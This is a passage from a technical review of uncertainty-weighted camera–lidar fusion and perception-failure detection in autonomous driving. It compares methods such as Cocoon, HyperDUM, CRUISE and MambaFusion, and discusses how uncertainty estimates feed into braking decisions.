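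To set the weights, the network has to compare uncertainties that have no common scale, because features have no physical unit or shared meaning across sensors. Suppose the camera's feature for a cyclist is a distance of 12 from typical camera features, and the lidar's is a distance of 3 from typical lidar features. The lidar is not necessarily more reliable, because its features may vary less. ProbEn avoids this problem by combining probabilities, which mean the same thing for every sensor if they are calibrated.

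### Entropy as a common unit

An early solution was to measure the sensor data instead of the network's output. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, used entropy, which measures how varied the readings are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of readings with the value i. An all-black patch of an image has an entropy of 0 bits, and a patch whose pixels are spread evenly over 16 brightness levels has 4 bits. Entropy can be measured in bits for any kind of data, so all the sensors share one scale. The network has separate branches for a colour camera, lidar, radar and a near-infrared camera with its own flash. The branches exchange features throughout, and the measured entropy controls this exchange.

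The researchers wanted a network that could handle fog without having trained on it, because thick fog occurs in only 0.01% of typical driving in North America. Fog also affects sensors unequally. In their fog chamber, dense fog cut the lidar's range to about 25 metres, while radar waves scatter little in fog. They trained the network on clear weather and tested it on fog and snow from 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. These recordings form the STF dataset, which the UMoE experiments also used. On difficult cases, the network beat earlier fusion methods by more than 8% in average precision (AP). The gain also appeared in clear weather, so some of it probably comes from the network's design rather than its handling of fog.

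Entropy measures variety rather than useful information. It is low for a camera that sees only darkness but high for one that outputs random noise.

### How Cocoon compares camera and lidar

Cocoon adds uncertainty weights to an existing detector such as FUTR3D. It borrows from conformal prediction, which judges a new case by comparing its error with errors on calibration data. Inside a network there is no labelled "true feature" from which to calculate an error, so Cocoon learns a substitute. It works as follows:

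1. FUTR3D starts with 900 queries, each a slot for one possible object, and computes a camera feature and a lidar feature for each.
2. A small network, the feature aligner, converts both features into points in a common space of 128 dimensions.
3. Each class has a reference point in this space, called a feature impression, which serves as the surrogate ground truth.
4. The nonconformity score is the distance from a sensor's point to the nearest reference point.
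5. Cocoon calculates P, the share of calibration scores that are at least as large as this one. A high P means that the feature is unusually close to a reference point.
6. Cocoon turns the two sensors' values of P into weights.

The aligner and the reference points train together. Each reference point w should be the geometric median of its class's points hᵢ, meaning the point with the smallest total distance to them. At the median, equal pulls towards all the points cancel out:

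Σ (hᵢ − w) ÷ |hᵢ − w| = 0

The training loss penalises departures from this condition, draws both sensors' points towards their reference point, and pushes the reference points of different classes apart.

The weights depend on P and on a stability score S, which falls if the nearest reference point keeps changing between the six layers of the network's decoder. For the camera:

Q_camera = P_camera ÷ (P_camera + P_lidar)

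weight = Q_camera S_camera ÷ (Q_camera S_camera + Q_lidar S_lidar)

If P is 0.6 for the camera and 0.2 for the lidar, Q is 0.75 for the camera and 0.25 for the lidar. If their stability scores are equal, these are also the weights. If the camera's stability score is twice the lidar's, the camera's weight rises to 0.86.

In one scene, a person stood beside a traffic cone and a construction vehicle. The camera's point was closest to "pedestrian" in all six layers, at a distance of about 0.1. The lidar's nearest class changed to "motorcycle" in one layer and "traffic cone" in another, and its distance reached 8.7. Cocoon therefore assigned the camera lower uncertainty.

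### What Cocoon gains and costs

The table gives the mAP on nuScenes in per cent. The late-fusion baseline runs a camera-only and a lidar-only version of FUTR3D and merges their boxes with an enhanced form of non-maximum suppression (NMS).

| Test | Late fusion | Fixed fusion | Cocoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 63.93 | 66.16 | 66.80 |
| Clear night | 42.92 | 44.51 | 45.68 |
| Rainy night | 22.56 | 27.26 | 27.98 |
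| Cameras blacked out | 39.39 | 45.13 | about 52 |

Cocoon gained about a point or less in the first three tests, but nearly 7 points (15% in relative terms) with the cameras blacked out. Most of the benefit therefore came in an extreme case that software could also detect by checking for black images.

Adaptive weights do not always help. AdapNet, which learns one weight per sensor for the whole scene, reached 62.33% in normal conditions and 21.58% on rainy nights, well below fixed fusion.

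Cocoon also raised FUTR3D's processing time from 1.1 to 1.6 seconds per frame on an older graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in the extra half second. Calculating the scores in only the last three layers reduced the time to 1.3 seconds and kept most of the gain during a blackout, with an mAP of 51.3%. But in normal conditions this version scored 66.28%, almost the same as fixed fusion.

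On a second detector, TransFusion, Cocoon added no measurable delay but improved accuracy much less. In a test on 120 samples, it raised mAP from 74.0% to 74.7% in normal conditions and from 67.2% to 67.3% with the cameras blacked out. TransFusion loses much less accuracy than FUTR3D when the cameras fail, so the weights had less to recover.

### Comparing features with the training data

Another approach treats a feature as uncertain if it differs from those in the training data. *Hyperdimensional Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Uncertainty Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles Perception* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called HyperDUM. It converts each feature into a much longer vector, of up to 10,000 numbers, and adds up the vectors from training scenes of the same kind to form a prototype. On aiMotive, a dataset with cameras, lidar and radar, the kinds are highway,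 urban, night and rain.

Adding vectors works because unrelated vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them and 0 with any third vector perpendicular to both. A prototype therefore stays similar to the examples added to it and dissimilar to unrelated ones.

For new data, HyperDUM calculates how similar each sensor's features are to every prototype. These similarities always lie between −1 and 1, but a value of 0.4 may mean something different for a camera than for a lidar, so a layer trained on the detection task converts them into weights between 0 and 1. The weights may partly reflect recognition of the conditions rather than uncertainty. For example, the layer can learn to reduce the camera's weight when its features closely match the "night" prototype, even though a close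 match means the features are familiar.

HyperDUM raised the mean AP on aiMotive from 65.67% to 66.70%. Four other uncertainty estimates, fed into the same kind of learned layer, all lowered the mean. The estimate based on Monte Carlo dropout reduced it to 64.56% and reduced AP in rain from 42.75% to 35.58%.

HyperDUM also lowered AP for objects more than 75 metres away in rain, from 42.65% to 40.54%. Chen and colleagues (not the ProbEn group) suggest that distance and rain together made the weights very small, while the unweighted network could still make predictions from the faint evidence. HyperDUM scales each sensor separately, so it can suppress both at once. It also needs training scenes labelled with driving conditions, which the researchers consider its main limitation.

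CRUISE, by Wang and colleagues, compares features at each location instead. It stores the features of a quarter of the training frames and measures how far each new feature is from the nearest stored one at the same location. A large distance may mean the sensor is failing, or only that the scene is new. To tell the two apart, CRUISE passes the distances to AnomalyGPT, a vision-language model (a network that handles both images and text). AnomalyGPT was built to find defects in industrial products, and Wang and colleagues adapted it to driving data. It outputs a map of uncertain regions, which CRUISE uses to suppress features before it weights the sensors.

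The weights come from an overall uncertainty Q between 0 and 1 for each sensor. With the researchers' settings, each weight is proportional to:

e^(−Q) + 0.5 × variance of Q across the sensors

The variance is the same for every sensor, so adding it makes the weights more equal. This effect is largest when the sensors' uncertainties differ most, which is when unequal weights would be most useful. If one of three sensors has an uncertainty of 1 and the others have 0, the uncertain sensor still gets 18% of the weight, compared with 16% without the variance term. Much of the protection against a failed sensor must therefore come from the earlier suppression step.

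On aiMotive, CRUISE raised mean AP from 65.85% to 68.37%, although another table in the paper gives 73.42% for what appears to be the same complete system. On MFNet, a set of colour and thermal images with a class label for every pixel, it raised mean intersection over union (IoU) from 58.47% to 59.78%.

CRUISE had a mean AP of 65.89% on blurred or badly exposed images and noisy lidar data, compared with 63.98% for the next-best uncertainty method in the table. That table omits HyperDUM, which scored 65.16% in what may be the same test. The two papers, which share several authors, give identical figures for the other four methods, but one describes the lidar corruption as noise and the other as fog.

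The vision-language model contributes to the result. With only the raw distances, AP in this test was 63.56%. But the researchers checked the uncertainty maps only by looking at examples, and they leave detecting when the model's guidance is unreliable to future work. The whole system takes 0.64 to 0.70 seconds per frame.

### Variances without measured errors

Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, use the same inverse-variance weighting as ProbEn does for boxes, but apply it to features. The network divides the ground around the car into cells, and each sensor's branch predicts a variance for every cell. A separate gate g, between 0 and 1, reflects conditions such as distance, occlusion and the number of lidar points:

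camera weight = (g ÷ σ_C²) ÷ (g ÷ σ_C² + (1 − g) ÷ σ_L²)

If g is 0.5 and the variances are 4 for the camera and 1 for the lidar, the camera's weight is 0.2.

These variances do not have to match any measured error. Multiplying both by ten leaves the weights unchanged, so training on the detection task can determine only their ratio. MambaFusion adds a loss that sums the absolute values of the variances' logarithms, which pushes every variance towards 1. Removing this loss lowered mAP from 74.9% to 74.2%, so it helps detection, but it does not compare each variance with the actual error of the box, as the negative log-likelihood used for variance outputs does.

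MambaFusion's 74.9% mAP on nuScenes is well above Cocoon's 66.8%, but the network also has a new lidar encoder, uses earlier frames and refines its detections in several more steps. The main comparison of its components does not test the gate or the variance weighting alone, so their contribution is unknown. In simulated snow, which degrades both sensors, MambaFusion's mAP fell by almost 10 points to 65.2%, while that of a competing network, RoboFusion, fell only from 69.9% to 67.1%.

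### A map of measured reliability

Cao and colleagues estimate reliability before the car drives. They run their camera-only and lidar-only detectors on the nuScenes training scenes and fit a map that predicts each detector's recall from distance, direction and the density of lidar points. This addresses the problem of scale most directly, because a recall of 0.6 means the same thing for either sensor.

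A small added layer combines the map with the features. Each sensor's weight is proportional to:

e^(feature score) × recall^λ

The network learns the feature score and the exponent λ. If the feature scores are equal and recall is 37.9% for the camera and 57.1% for the lidar, as measured at 30 to 50 metres, the camera's weight is 0.40 when λ is 1 and 0.31 when λ is 2.

The researchers added the map to four trained detectors and retrained only the part that fuses the sensors. The table gives the mAP on nuScenes as a percentage, averaged over five runs.

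| Detector | Original | With map | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 67.5 | 68.8 | 1.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 69.6 | 1.1 |
| FUTR3D | 67.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 |
| GAFusion | 72.1 | 72.2 | 0.1 |

The gain for GAFusion was not statistically significant. GAFusion already adapts its fusion to the scene, so it may have learned much of what the map contains.

Further tests on BEVFusion give good evidence that the map's content matters. Retraining the fusion stage with the new layer but without the map raised mAP by only 0.3 points, and using a random map left mAP 0.2 points below the original. A map based only on distance and direction gained 0.2 points, and adding lidar point density raised this to 0.6. The full gain of 1.1 required separate models for different distance ranges. The layer adds only half a millisecond per frame.

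The map covers missed objects but not false alarms, so a sensor that finds many pedestrians but also reports many that aren't there would look reliable. The map also has no input for weather or light. Fog can affect it only through the number of lidar points, and darkness, which mainly affects the camera, may hardly change it. Cao and colleagues suggest combining the map with an estimate made while driving, such as Cocoon's, but have not tested this.

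### One network or separate detectors

The main argument for fusing features is that they contain evidence too weak for either detector to report. Suppose one region in 100 contains a pedestrian, and two independent sensors each raise the probability for a particular region to 0.04. Combining their evidence raises it to about 0.15. If both detectors discard everything below 0.05, late fusion receives nothing to combine. Lower cut-offs, such as those in CLOCs, recover some of this evidence but also pass on many more false candidates.

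Most direct comparisons favour fusing features. In the Cocoon tests, fixed feature-level fusion beat late fusion in every row of the table. When Cao and colleagues used their map to weight the scores of separate detectors, mAP was 66.7%, compared with 69.6% for BEVFusion with the map. Neither study tested ProbEn. But on rare classes, the late-fusion method of Ma and colleagues beat the single network CCF, partly because the late-fusion method's camera detector could train without paired data.

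Bijelic and colleagues criticize late fusion for assuming that an object visible to one sensor is also visible to the others, which is often false in bad weather. This criticism is fair for methods that delete detections made by only one sensor, but it does not apply to ProbEn, which keeps them.

Separate detectors have an advantage when a sensor fails completely. TransFusion-L uses only lidar, so losing the cameras would not affect its mAP of 65.5% on nuScenes. FUTR3D with Cocoon fell to about 52% when its cameras went black. MambaFusion, which was trained with one sensor's data randomly removed, kept 85% of its mAP without cameras, or about 64%. These are different detectors, so the comparison is rough. A late-fusion system must also detect that the camera has failed. In the Cocoon tests, late fusion fell to 39.39% because it kept merging the output of a camera detector that was processing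 black images.

Engineers can also test and replace separate detectors one at a time. Changing the camera in a feature-level system requires them to retrain at least the fusion stage and retest the whole network. Cao and colleagues argue that a safety case needs evidence of where a system relies on each sensor. Unlike ordinary fusion weights, their map lets engineers look up the assumed reliability at any location before the car drives. But the final weight also depends on the learned feature score, which the map does not show. A simpler version that takes its weights directly from the map is easier to inspect and still gained 0.7 points on BEVFusion. However, the network's own fusion step still follows, and its learned weights are hard to interpret.

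### Whether a useful weight is a valid uncertainty

A weight is useful if it favours the better sensor, but an uncertainty is valid only if it predicts how often the sensor or the detection is wrong. A planner needs that error rate to decide whether to brake. Weights that add up to 1 cannot provide it, because two clear views of a pedestrian and two views ruined by snow can both produce weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

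Cocoon calculates an uncertainty and then converts it into a weight. It tests the validity of that uncertainty by measuring coverage on ten tabular datasets, on subjects such as medical spending and blog comments. Coverage was between 89.9% and 90.3%, against a target of 90%. However, ordinary conformal prediction came almost as close, at 89.7% to 90.5%, and conformal prediction reaches its target on exchangeable data even with a poor nonconformity score. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the score identifies unreliable sensors, and no evidence about driving.

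One of the driving examples shows that a sensor can have low uncertainty and still be wrong about an object's class. For a partly hidden construction vehicle, the lidar's nearest reference points were "truck" and "trailer" in all six layers. Cho and colleagues describe the lidar as providing more certain information because its distances were mostly shorter than the camera's and its nearest class changed less often. Favouring the lidar may still have helped to locate the vehicle.

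The reliability map comes closest to a valid uncertainty estimate because it starts from measured frequencies. But those frequencies were measured on two separate detectors, not on the camera and lidar branches of the network that uses the map. Cao and colleagues also report how the map affects mAP, but not how closely its predicted recalls match the recalls in new scenes.

A direct test would group objects by their estimated uncertainty and count the errors in each group. The papers on Cocoon, HyperDUM, CRUISE and MambaFusion report no such test for detected objects. HyperDUM lowered the expected calibration error from 0.0153 to 0.0120, but that error was measured on another dataset, for the class probabilities of individual pixels after the network had applied the weights.

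## Whether uncertainty reveals perception failures

Failure detection means using an uncertainty estimate to find the detections, regions or frames where a perception system is wrong. It differs from calibration because a detector that gives every box the same score can be perfectly calibrated, even though its scores don't help identify which boxes are wrong. It also differs from robustness, which is how well a detector keeps its accuracy in bad conditions. Whether a detector loses most of its accuracy in fog or very little, its uncertainty estimates may or may not identify the errors it makes.

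### Measuring failure detection

The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three correct detections have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.6. The wrong detection has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct detection, so the AUROC is 0.83.

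One can also plot the remaining error against the share of cases rejected. In the example, the software rejects the most uncertain detections first:

| Rejected | Wrong among the rest | Correct detections kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 3 of 3 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 3 of 3 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 33% | 2 of 3 |
| 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 | 0% | 2 of 3 |

Researchers call this a risk-coverage curve, where "coverage" means the share of cases kept. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) recommends it as a standard measure in that field.

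For a car, the number of false alarms matters as much as the number of errors caught, because braking at every false alarm would endanger the traffic behind it. Suppose a monitor checks ten frames per second, and one frame in 1,000 contains a serious error. The monitor catches 90% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good frames. In an hour, it raises about 32 correct alarms and 360 false ones. About 11 of every 12 alarms are therefore false, even though the monitor's AUROC could be about 0.95.

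### False detections

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a lidar system can limit its false detections by rejecting the uncertain ones. They trained ensembles of four detectors on KITTI and nuScenes and looked only at cars. A detection required overlapping boxes from at least three of the four members. The researchers measured uncertainty in two ways:

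box disagreement = 1 − mean IoU between pairs of members' boxes

existence uncertainty = 1 − mean score of the four members

A member that found nothing counts as a score of 0. The table shows how well these measures separated correct from wrong detections when conditions changed.

| Change | Measure | AUROC | Share of detections that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, near to far | Box disagreement | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
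| nuScenes, near to far | Box disagreement | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| nuScenes, clear to rain | Existence uncertainty | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |

All the values are well above chance, so the ensembles' uncertainty does help identify wrong detections. It was less helpful at long range, where wrong detections were most common. Some of the "wrong" detections were boxes that overlapped a real car too little to count as correct, and some in KITTI may have been real cars that the annotators left out.

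In rain, the AUROC rose slightly, but the system became less reliable. With a threshold chosen in clear weather to keep the share of wrong detections below 10%, that share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. AUROC doesn't measure this change because it doesn't depend on how many detections are wrong or how they are spread over the frames.

Keeping wrong detections to 1% of those accepted typically meant discarding at least two-thirds of the correct detections, even with thresholds chosen for the same conditions. Each correct detection discarded corresponds to a real car that is not reported to the planner.

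It also takes a lot of data to show that a threshold meets such a limit. If α is the limit and δ is the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion, the minimum number of independent recordings is:

n = ln δ ÷ ln(1 − α), rounded up

Showing with 95% confidence that at most 1% of recordings contain an accepted false detection (α = 1%, δ = 5%) requires at least 299 recordings, even if none of them contains one. Testing the chosen threshold under Patel and Jung's stricter criterion requires at least 368 more. The nuScenes validation set has thousands of frames but only 150 scenes, and neighbouring frames are not independent because they show the same cars. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings, neither dataset was large enough to show that any threshold met the 1% limit.

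Other results for cameras agree but are harder to interpret. *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that false detections had a mean uncertainty 4 to 11 times that of correct ones, depending on the output measured. A few extreme values can produce such a ratio even if the two groups mostly overlap. *Ev-YOLO* (2026), which uses evidential outputs for classes and boxes, reports that its box uncertainty separates correct from wrong detections, and that it does so better on data that differ from the training set.

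Patel and Jung studied only cars, so their results do not show whether ensembles reveal classification errors, such as a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian.

### Weather and damaged data

Researchers usually test detectors in bad conditions by adding artificial corruptions to existing datasets, which keeps the annotations valid. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) did this for camera images and found that detectors that improved on artificial corruptions also improved in real rain, snow and fog. Li, Wang and colleagues tested eight detectors on lidar data with 25 types of corruption in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022).

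*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to camera and lidar together. It applied ten corruptions to nuScenes, each at three severity levels, and tested five fusion networks. The table shows what percentage of its normal NDS each of three networks kept. NDS is a score that combines mAP with the accuracy of the boxes.

| Corruption | CMT | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
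|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer lidar beams | 78.6 | 67.6 | 65.5 |
| Fog | 80.6 | 75.2 | 58.3 |
| Snow | 83.3 | 77.4 | 75.9 |
| Darkness | 94.8 | 96.9 | 92.9 |
| Missing camera frames | 97.4 | 97.4 | 84.2 |

These networks depended far more on lidar than on cameras. The benchmark measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the networks became less confident as their accuracy fell.

In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns and colleagues tested stated confidence under the same corruptions. They fitted all corrections on undamaged data. The table gives the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), in percentage points, for a camera detector and a lidar detector.

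| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic regression for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, plus familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The errors rose in every row because the scores changed less than precision did. The last row also uses a measure of how closely the network's features for an object resemble those of correctly detected objects in the training data. This similarity fell steadily as the researchers overexposed the images, which makes it a plausible warning sign, but using it to correct the scores reduced the calibration error by only about 0.2 points.

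Even badly calibrated confidence can give a rough warning. Oksuz and colleagues applied 15 types of corruption to photographs and calculated one uncertainty value per image from the detector's ordinary scores. The values rose with the severity of the corruption, and average precision (AP) was lower on the more uncertain images. Box uncertainty is less dependable. In Lou and colleagues' tests in real fog, it fell slightly for the lidar detector's false alarms.

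A monitor can also detect unusual input directly. *OCCUQ* (2025) measures how familiar a camera network's features are and uses this to separate corrupted nuScenes scenes from normal ones, which it did better than Monte Carlo dropout or ensembles of three or five networks. Success at this task is only indirect evidence of failure detection, because a network can still detect objects correctly in an unusual image and make errors in a clear one.

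### Lost sensors

A complete loss of data is the easiest failure to notice, because the software can check whether a new frame has arrived, but deciding what to do next is harder. *ModalPatch*, by Li and colleagues, predicts a missing sensor's features from the previous six frames. The researchers dropped camera and lidar data independently, so at a loss rate of 50%, both were missing in about a quarter of the frames. The table gives the mAP on nuScenes in per cent.

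| Detector | No loss | 10% lost | 30% lost | 50% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 59.7 | 48.9 | 35.5 |
| UniBEV with ModalPatch | 64.2 | 62.7 | 56.6 | 46.3 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 | 42.9 | 27.2 |
| CMT with ModalPatch | 70.1 | 68.0 | 58.8 | 44.2 |

Most of the improvement came from using earlier frames. Weighting the predicted features by their estimated uncertainty added only 1.0 to 1.4 points at a loss rate of 50%.

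Li and colleagues did not test whether this uncertainty could trigger an alarm, which a system like this needs. When both sensors are missing, the system can carry forward a car from earlier frames, but it cannot show a pedestrian who steps into the road during the gap. The planner would receive a list of objects that looks normal but is based entirely on old data.

Losing one sensor can also matter much more than losing the other. CMT kept 97% of its score in the missing-camera test but had an mAP of only 0.3% when it ran on cameras alone.

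### Unfamiliar objects

A detector may label an object outside its training classes as the nearest known class, or treat it as background. Open-set detection aims to report such objects as unknown. This is hard to test because training images already contain many unlabelled objects, such as bins and benches, which the detector has learned to ignore. Oksuz and colleagues argue that this leaves no clear definition of an unfamiliar detection, so they ask instead whether a detector can reject a whole unfamiliar image.

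Their image uncertainty is 1 minus the average score of the three most confident detections. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give an uncertainty of 0.2. They trained two detectors on driving images from nuImages, then compared 45,000 images from BDD100K with 110,000 images that contained none of the known classes. The AUROC was 0.973 for Faster R-CNN and 0.976 for ATSS.

The results depended heavily on which detections were included. Summing the uncertainties of all detections gave Faster R-CNN an AUROC of 0.27, worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this to the many low-scoring boxes that detectors output. In a related test on general photographs, ordinary scores also worked better than predicted box variances, with an AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.85 to 0.88.

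Unfamiliar images were harder to recognize as unfamiliar the more they resembled the training data. For detectors trained on general photographs, the AUROC was above 0.99 for pictures of house numbers but only 0.84 to 0.86 for everyday scenes with unknown objects.

A street with an unfamiliar object is harder still, because it usually contains familiar objects too. If three cars have scores of 0.95, the image uncertainty is 0.05 even if a horse stands in front of the vehicle. The high AUROCs therefore show that detectors can recognize unfamiliar scenes, which is much easier than recognizing an unfamiliar object in an ordinary scene.

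Oksuz and colleagues also combined image rejection, calibration and accuracy, including accuracy on corrupted images, into one score. The two driving detectors scored 43% and 45%, and the researchers advise extra care before using such detectors where safety depends on them.

### Why missed objects have no uncertainty

An object the detector misses has no box, and therefore no score or variance to warn of the error. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that misses far outnumbered false detections in the detectors of the time. Misses are also harder to notice during test drives, because a false detection often makes the car stop or swerve, while a missed object may have no visible effect.

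Ensembles could help reveal missed objects, because one member may find an object that the others miss, but the merging step often discards this evidence. Patel and Jung's software ignored any car that fewer than three members found. It also built every detection around a box from the first member, so it dropped any car that the first member missed, even if the other three found it. *Query2Uncertainty* deleted boxes that appeared in only one run.

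On nuScenes, Patel and Jung's ensemble matched only 40% of the annotated cars, a total that includes distant and hidden ones, even before it rejected any detections as uncertain. They conclude that a limit on false detections needs to be paired with a limit on missed objects. Otherwise, a system can meet the first limit by reporting almost nothing.

### Disagreement between sensors

If the lidar detector reports a car and the camera detector doesn't, one of them is wrong. In the nuScenes data of Cao and colleagues, such disagreements would reveal 46% of the cars the camera detector missed, but only 19% of those the lidar detector missed. False alarms cause disagreements too, so the software still has to determine which detector is right.

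A late-fusion system such as ProbEn already uses disagreement between detectors, because it keeps objects that only one detector finds. The objects it still misses are the ones that neither detector finds, so comparing the detectors' outputs does not reveal these misses.

### Gaps in tracks

Tracking software links detections of the same object over time. If a detector finds a pedestrian in five frames but not in the sixth, the tracker can predict where the person should be and flag the missing detection. This works even if every sensor misses the person in the sixth frame, as long as at least one found the person earlier. The software must allow for people who walk behind a parked car and for earlier detections that were false.

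A tracker cannot warn of an object that no sensor has detected yet. If a pedestrian is first detected in the seventh frame, the software can infer that it probably missed them in the first six. At 50 km/h and ten frames per second, the car has travelled about 8 metres in that time. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), which identifies five mechanisms inside detectors that cause misses, suggests using such late detections to find which part of the detector failed and to retrain it. *Failing to Learn* likewise looks for inconsistencies between detections on pairs of images to find errors in unlabelled recordings.

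### Networks that predict misses

Another option is to train a second network to recognize scenes in which the detector tends to miss something. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2019) describes an early version for traffic signs that uses the detector's internal features. This approach can work even if the detector outputs no boxes.

In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) apply the idea to vehicles and people in camera images. They run a trained detector on new labelled images and mark every frame in which it missed at least one object. A small network then learns to predict these marks from features in four of the detector's layers. The table compares this network with one that receives only the detector's scores. The last column gives the share of frames with a missed object for which LFA raised no alarm.

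| Dataset and detector | AUROC, scores only | AUROC, LFA | Overlooked by LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.85 | 0.91 | 21% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 13% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.72 | 3% |

The features clearly helped on KITTI but added little on BDD100K, which has more varied weather and lighting. The scores alone also did better than chance. Scenes with many uncertain detections probably tend to contain missed objects too, even though a missed object has no score of its own.

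The 3% in the last row came with many false alarms. If a monitor catches a share r of the bad frames and raises false alarms on a share f of the good ones, its AUROC must be at least r × (1 − f). For r = 0.97 and an AUROC of 0.72, f must be at least 0.26. At ten frames per second, that is more than two false alarms every second when the detector is missing nothing.

Keser and Knoll show two false alarms in KITTI scenes where the annotators had left out distant vehicles or a bicycle, and suggest that LFA may be detecting gaps in the labels. But the detector had found those objects, so the missing labels do not explain why a network trained to predict the detector's misses raised an alarm.

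An alarm for a whole frame does not show where the missed object is, and it treats missing a half-hidden car far away the same as missing a child in front of the bumper. *Uncertainty Meets Diversity* (2025) trains a network to predict how many objects a detector has missed, but it does this for indoor scenes, to help choose which data to label next.

When all the sensors miss an object, a network like this can still raise an alarm if it has learned that detectors often miss objects in such scenes. It responds to difficult conditions, such as a dark, crowded street, and needs no trace of the object, so it would also raise an alarm on a similar street where the detector had found everyone.

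### Maps of occupied space

An occupancy map divides the space around the car into small cells and marks which ones contain something solid. If no detection covers a group of occupied cells in the road, the software has found an unexplained obstacle. This check works without identifying the obstacle, so it is the most direct safeguard when an object is unfamiliar or the detector fails to recognize a person.

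An occupancy map can also be wrong. *OCCUQ* adds an uncertainty estimate to a network that predicts occupancy from six cameras. The researchers had no labels for unfamiliar content in individual cells, so they tested the estimate only on whole scenes and larger regions. Their results do not show how many missed road users an occupancy map would reveal, or how often it would report an obstacle on an empty road.

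A map can help when both detectors miss an object, but only if a sensor received some data from the object. A pedestrian 50 metres away may return eight lidar points, too few for the lidar detector to recognize a person but perhaps enough to mark a cell as occupied. If the pedestrian is standing behind a parked van, no sensor receives any data from them, so the map cannot show that they are there.

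In that case, the software can still record which cells it has not observed. A laser pulse that travels 40 metres before it hits a wall shows that the space along its path is empty. No pulse reaches the cells behind the van, so the map should label them unknown rather than empty. It should do the same for the road beyond the lidar's range in dense fog. An unknown cell is not evidence that a person is there, and every street with parked cars contains thousands of unknown cells, so an alarm for each would be useless.

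## Whether uncertainty estimates make driving safer

An uncertainty estimate can prevent a crash only by changing what the vehicle does. The estimate has to be accurate, and the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's speed and path, has to receive it in time to act and has to use it. The response, such as slowing, stopping or handing control to a person, also has to be safe, because a car that stops in a fast lane for a false alarm may be hit from behind.

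Even a short delay in braking can cause a collision. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop, which is the distance it covers in one second at that speed. If a warning comes one second before the car would hit a pedestrian and the brakes act at once, the car just stops in time. If braking starts half a second later, the car hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h.

### When a 30% chance of a pedestrian justifies braking

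Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path with a probability p of 0.3. Hitting the person at full speed would cause 100 units of harm. Braking hard prevents the collision but causes 5 units of harm, mainly because of the risk from traffic behind. Slowing gently causes 1 unit and reduces the harm of a collision to 20 units. The table lists the expected harm of each action.

| Action | Formula | p = 0.3 | p = 0.03 |
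|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 100p | 30 | 3 |
| Slow gently | 1 + 20p | 7 | 1.6 |
| Brake hard | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Braking hard is best when the probability that someone is there is above 0.2, slowing gently is best between 0.0125 and 0.2, and keeping the same speed is best below 0.0125. At a probability of 0.3, then, it is best to brake hard even though there is probably nobody there, and at 0.03 it is best to slow gently.

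Many planners never receive such a detection. In the driving tests of *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), for instance, the planners receive only detections that score above a fixed cut-off for each detector and class. With a cut-off of 0.5, the car in the example would keep its speed, and the expected harm would be 30.

A planner that receives the probability can adjust its response when the penalties for its actions change. For example, if a lorry is following closely and the penalty for hard braking is 20 units instead of 5, slowing gently becomes the best response to a probability of 0.3. A lower fixed cut-off would solve the problem only if the penalties never changed.

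The calculation also depends on calibration. If the detector reports 0.3 when the true probability is 0.03, the car brakes hard and the expected harm is 5 instead of 1.6. If it reports 0.01 when the true probability is 0.3, the car keeps its speed and the expected harm is 30 instead of 5.

ProbEn can also underestimate the probability that an object is present when its detectors share evidence. Suppose a camera and a lidar detector both correctly assign a region a probability of 0.3, and the lidar adds no information beyond the camera's. The combined probability should still be 0.3, but with an even prior ProbEn gives 0.16. The planner then slows gently instead of braking hard. This error might not change average precision (AP).

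In *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, Taş and Stiller (2020) describe a planner that uses the probability that a detected object exists. They argue that ordinary planners treat all objects alike and so drive too cautiously around false detections. Their planner jointly considers the manoeuvres for the case where the object is real and the case where it is not. It reacts mildly to an object that probably doesn't exist, but keeps enough room to avoid a collision if the object turns out to be real.

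### Turning uncertainty about position into distance

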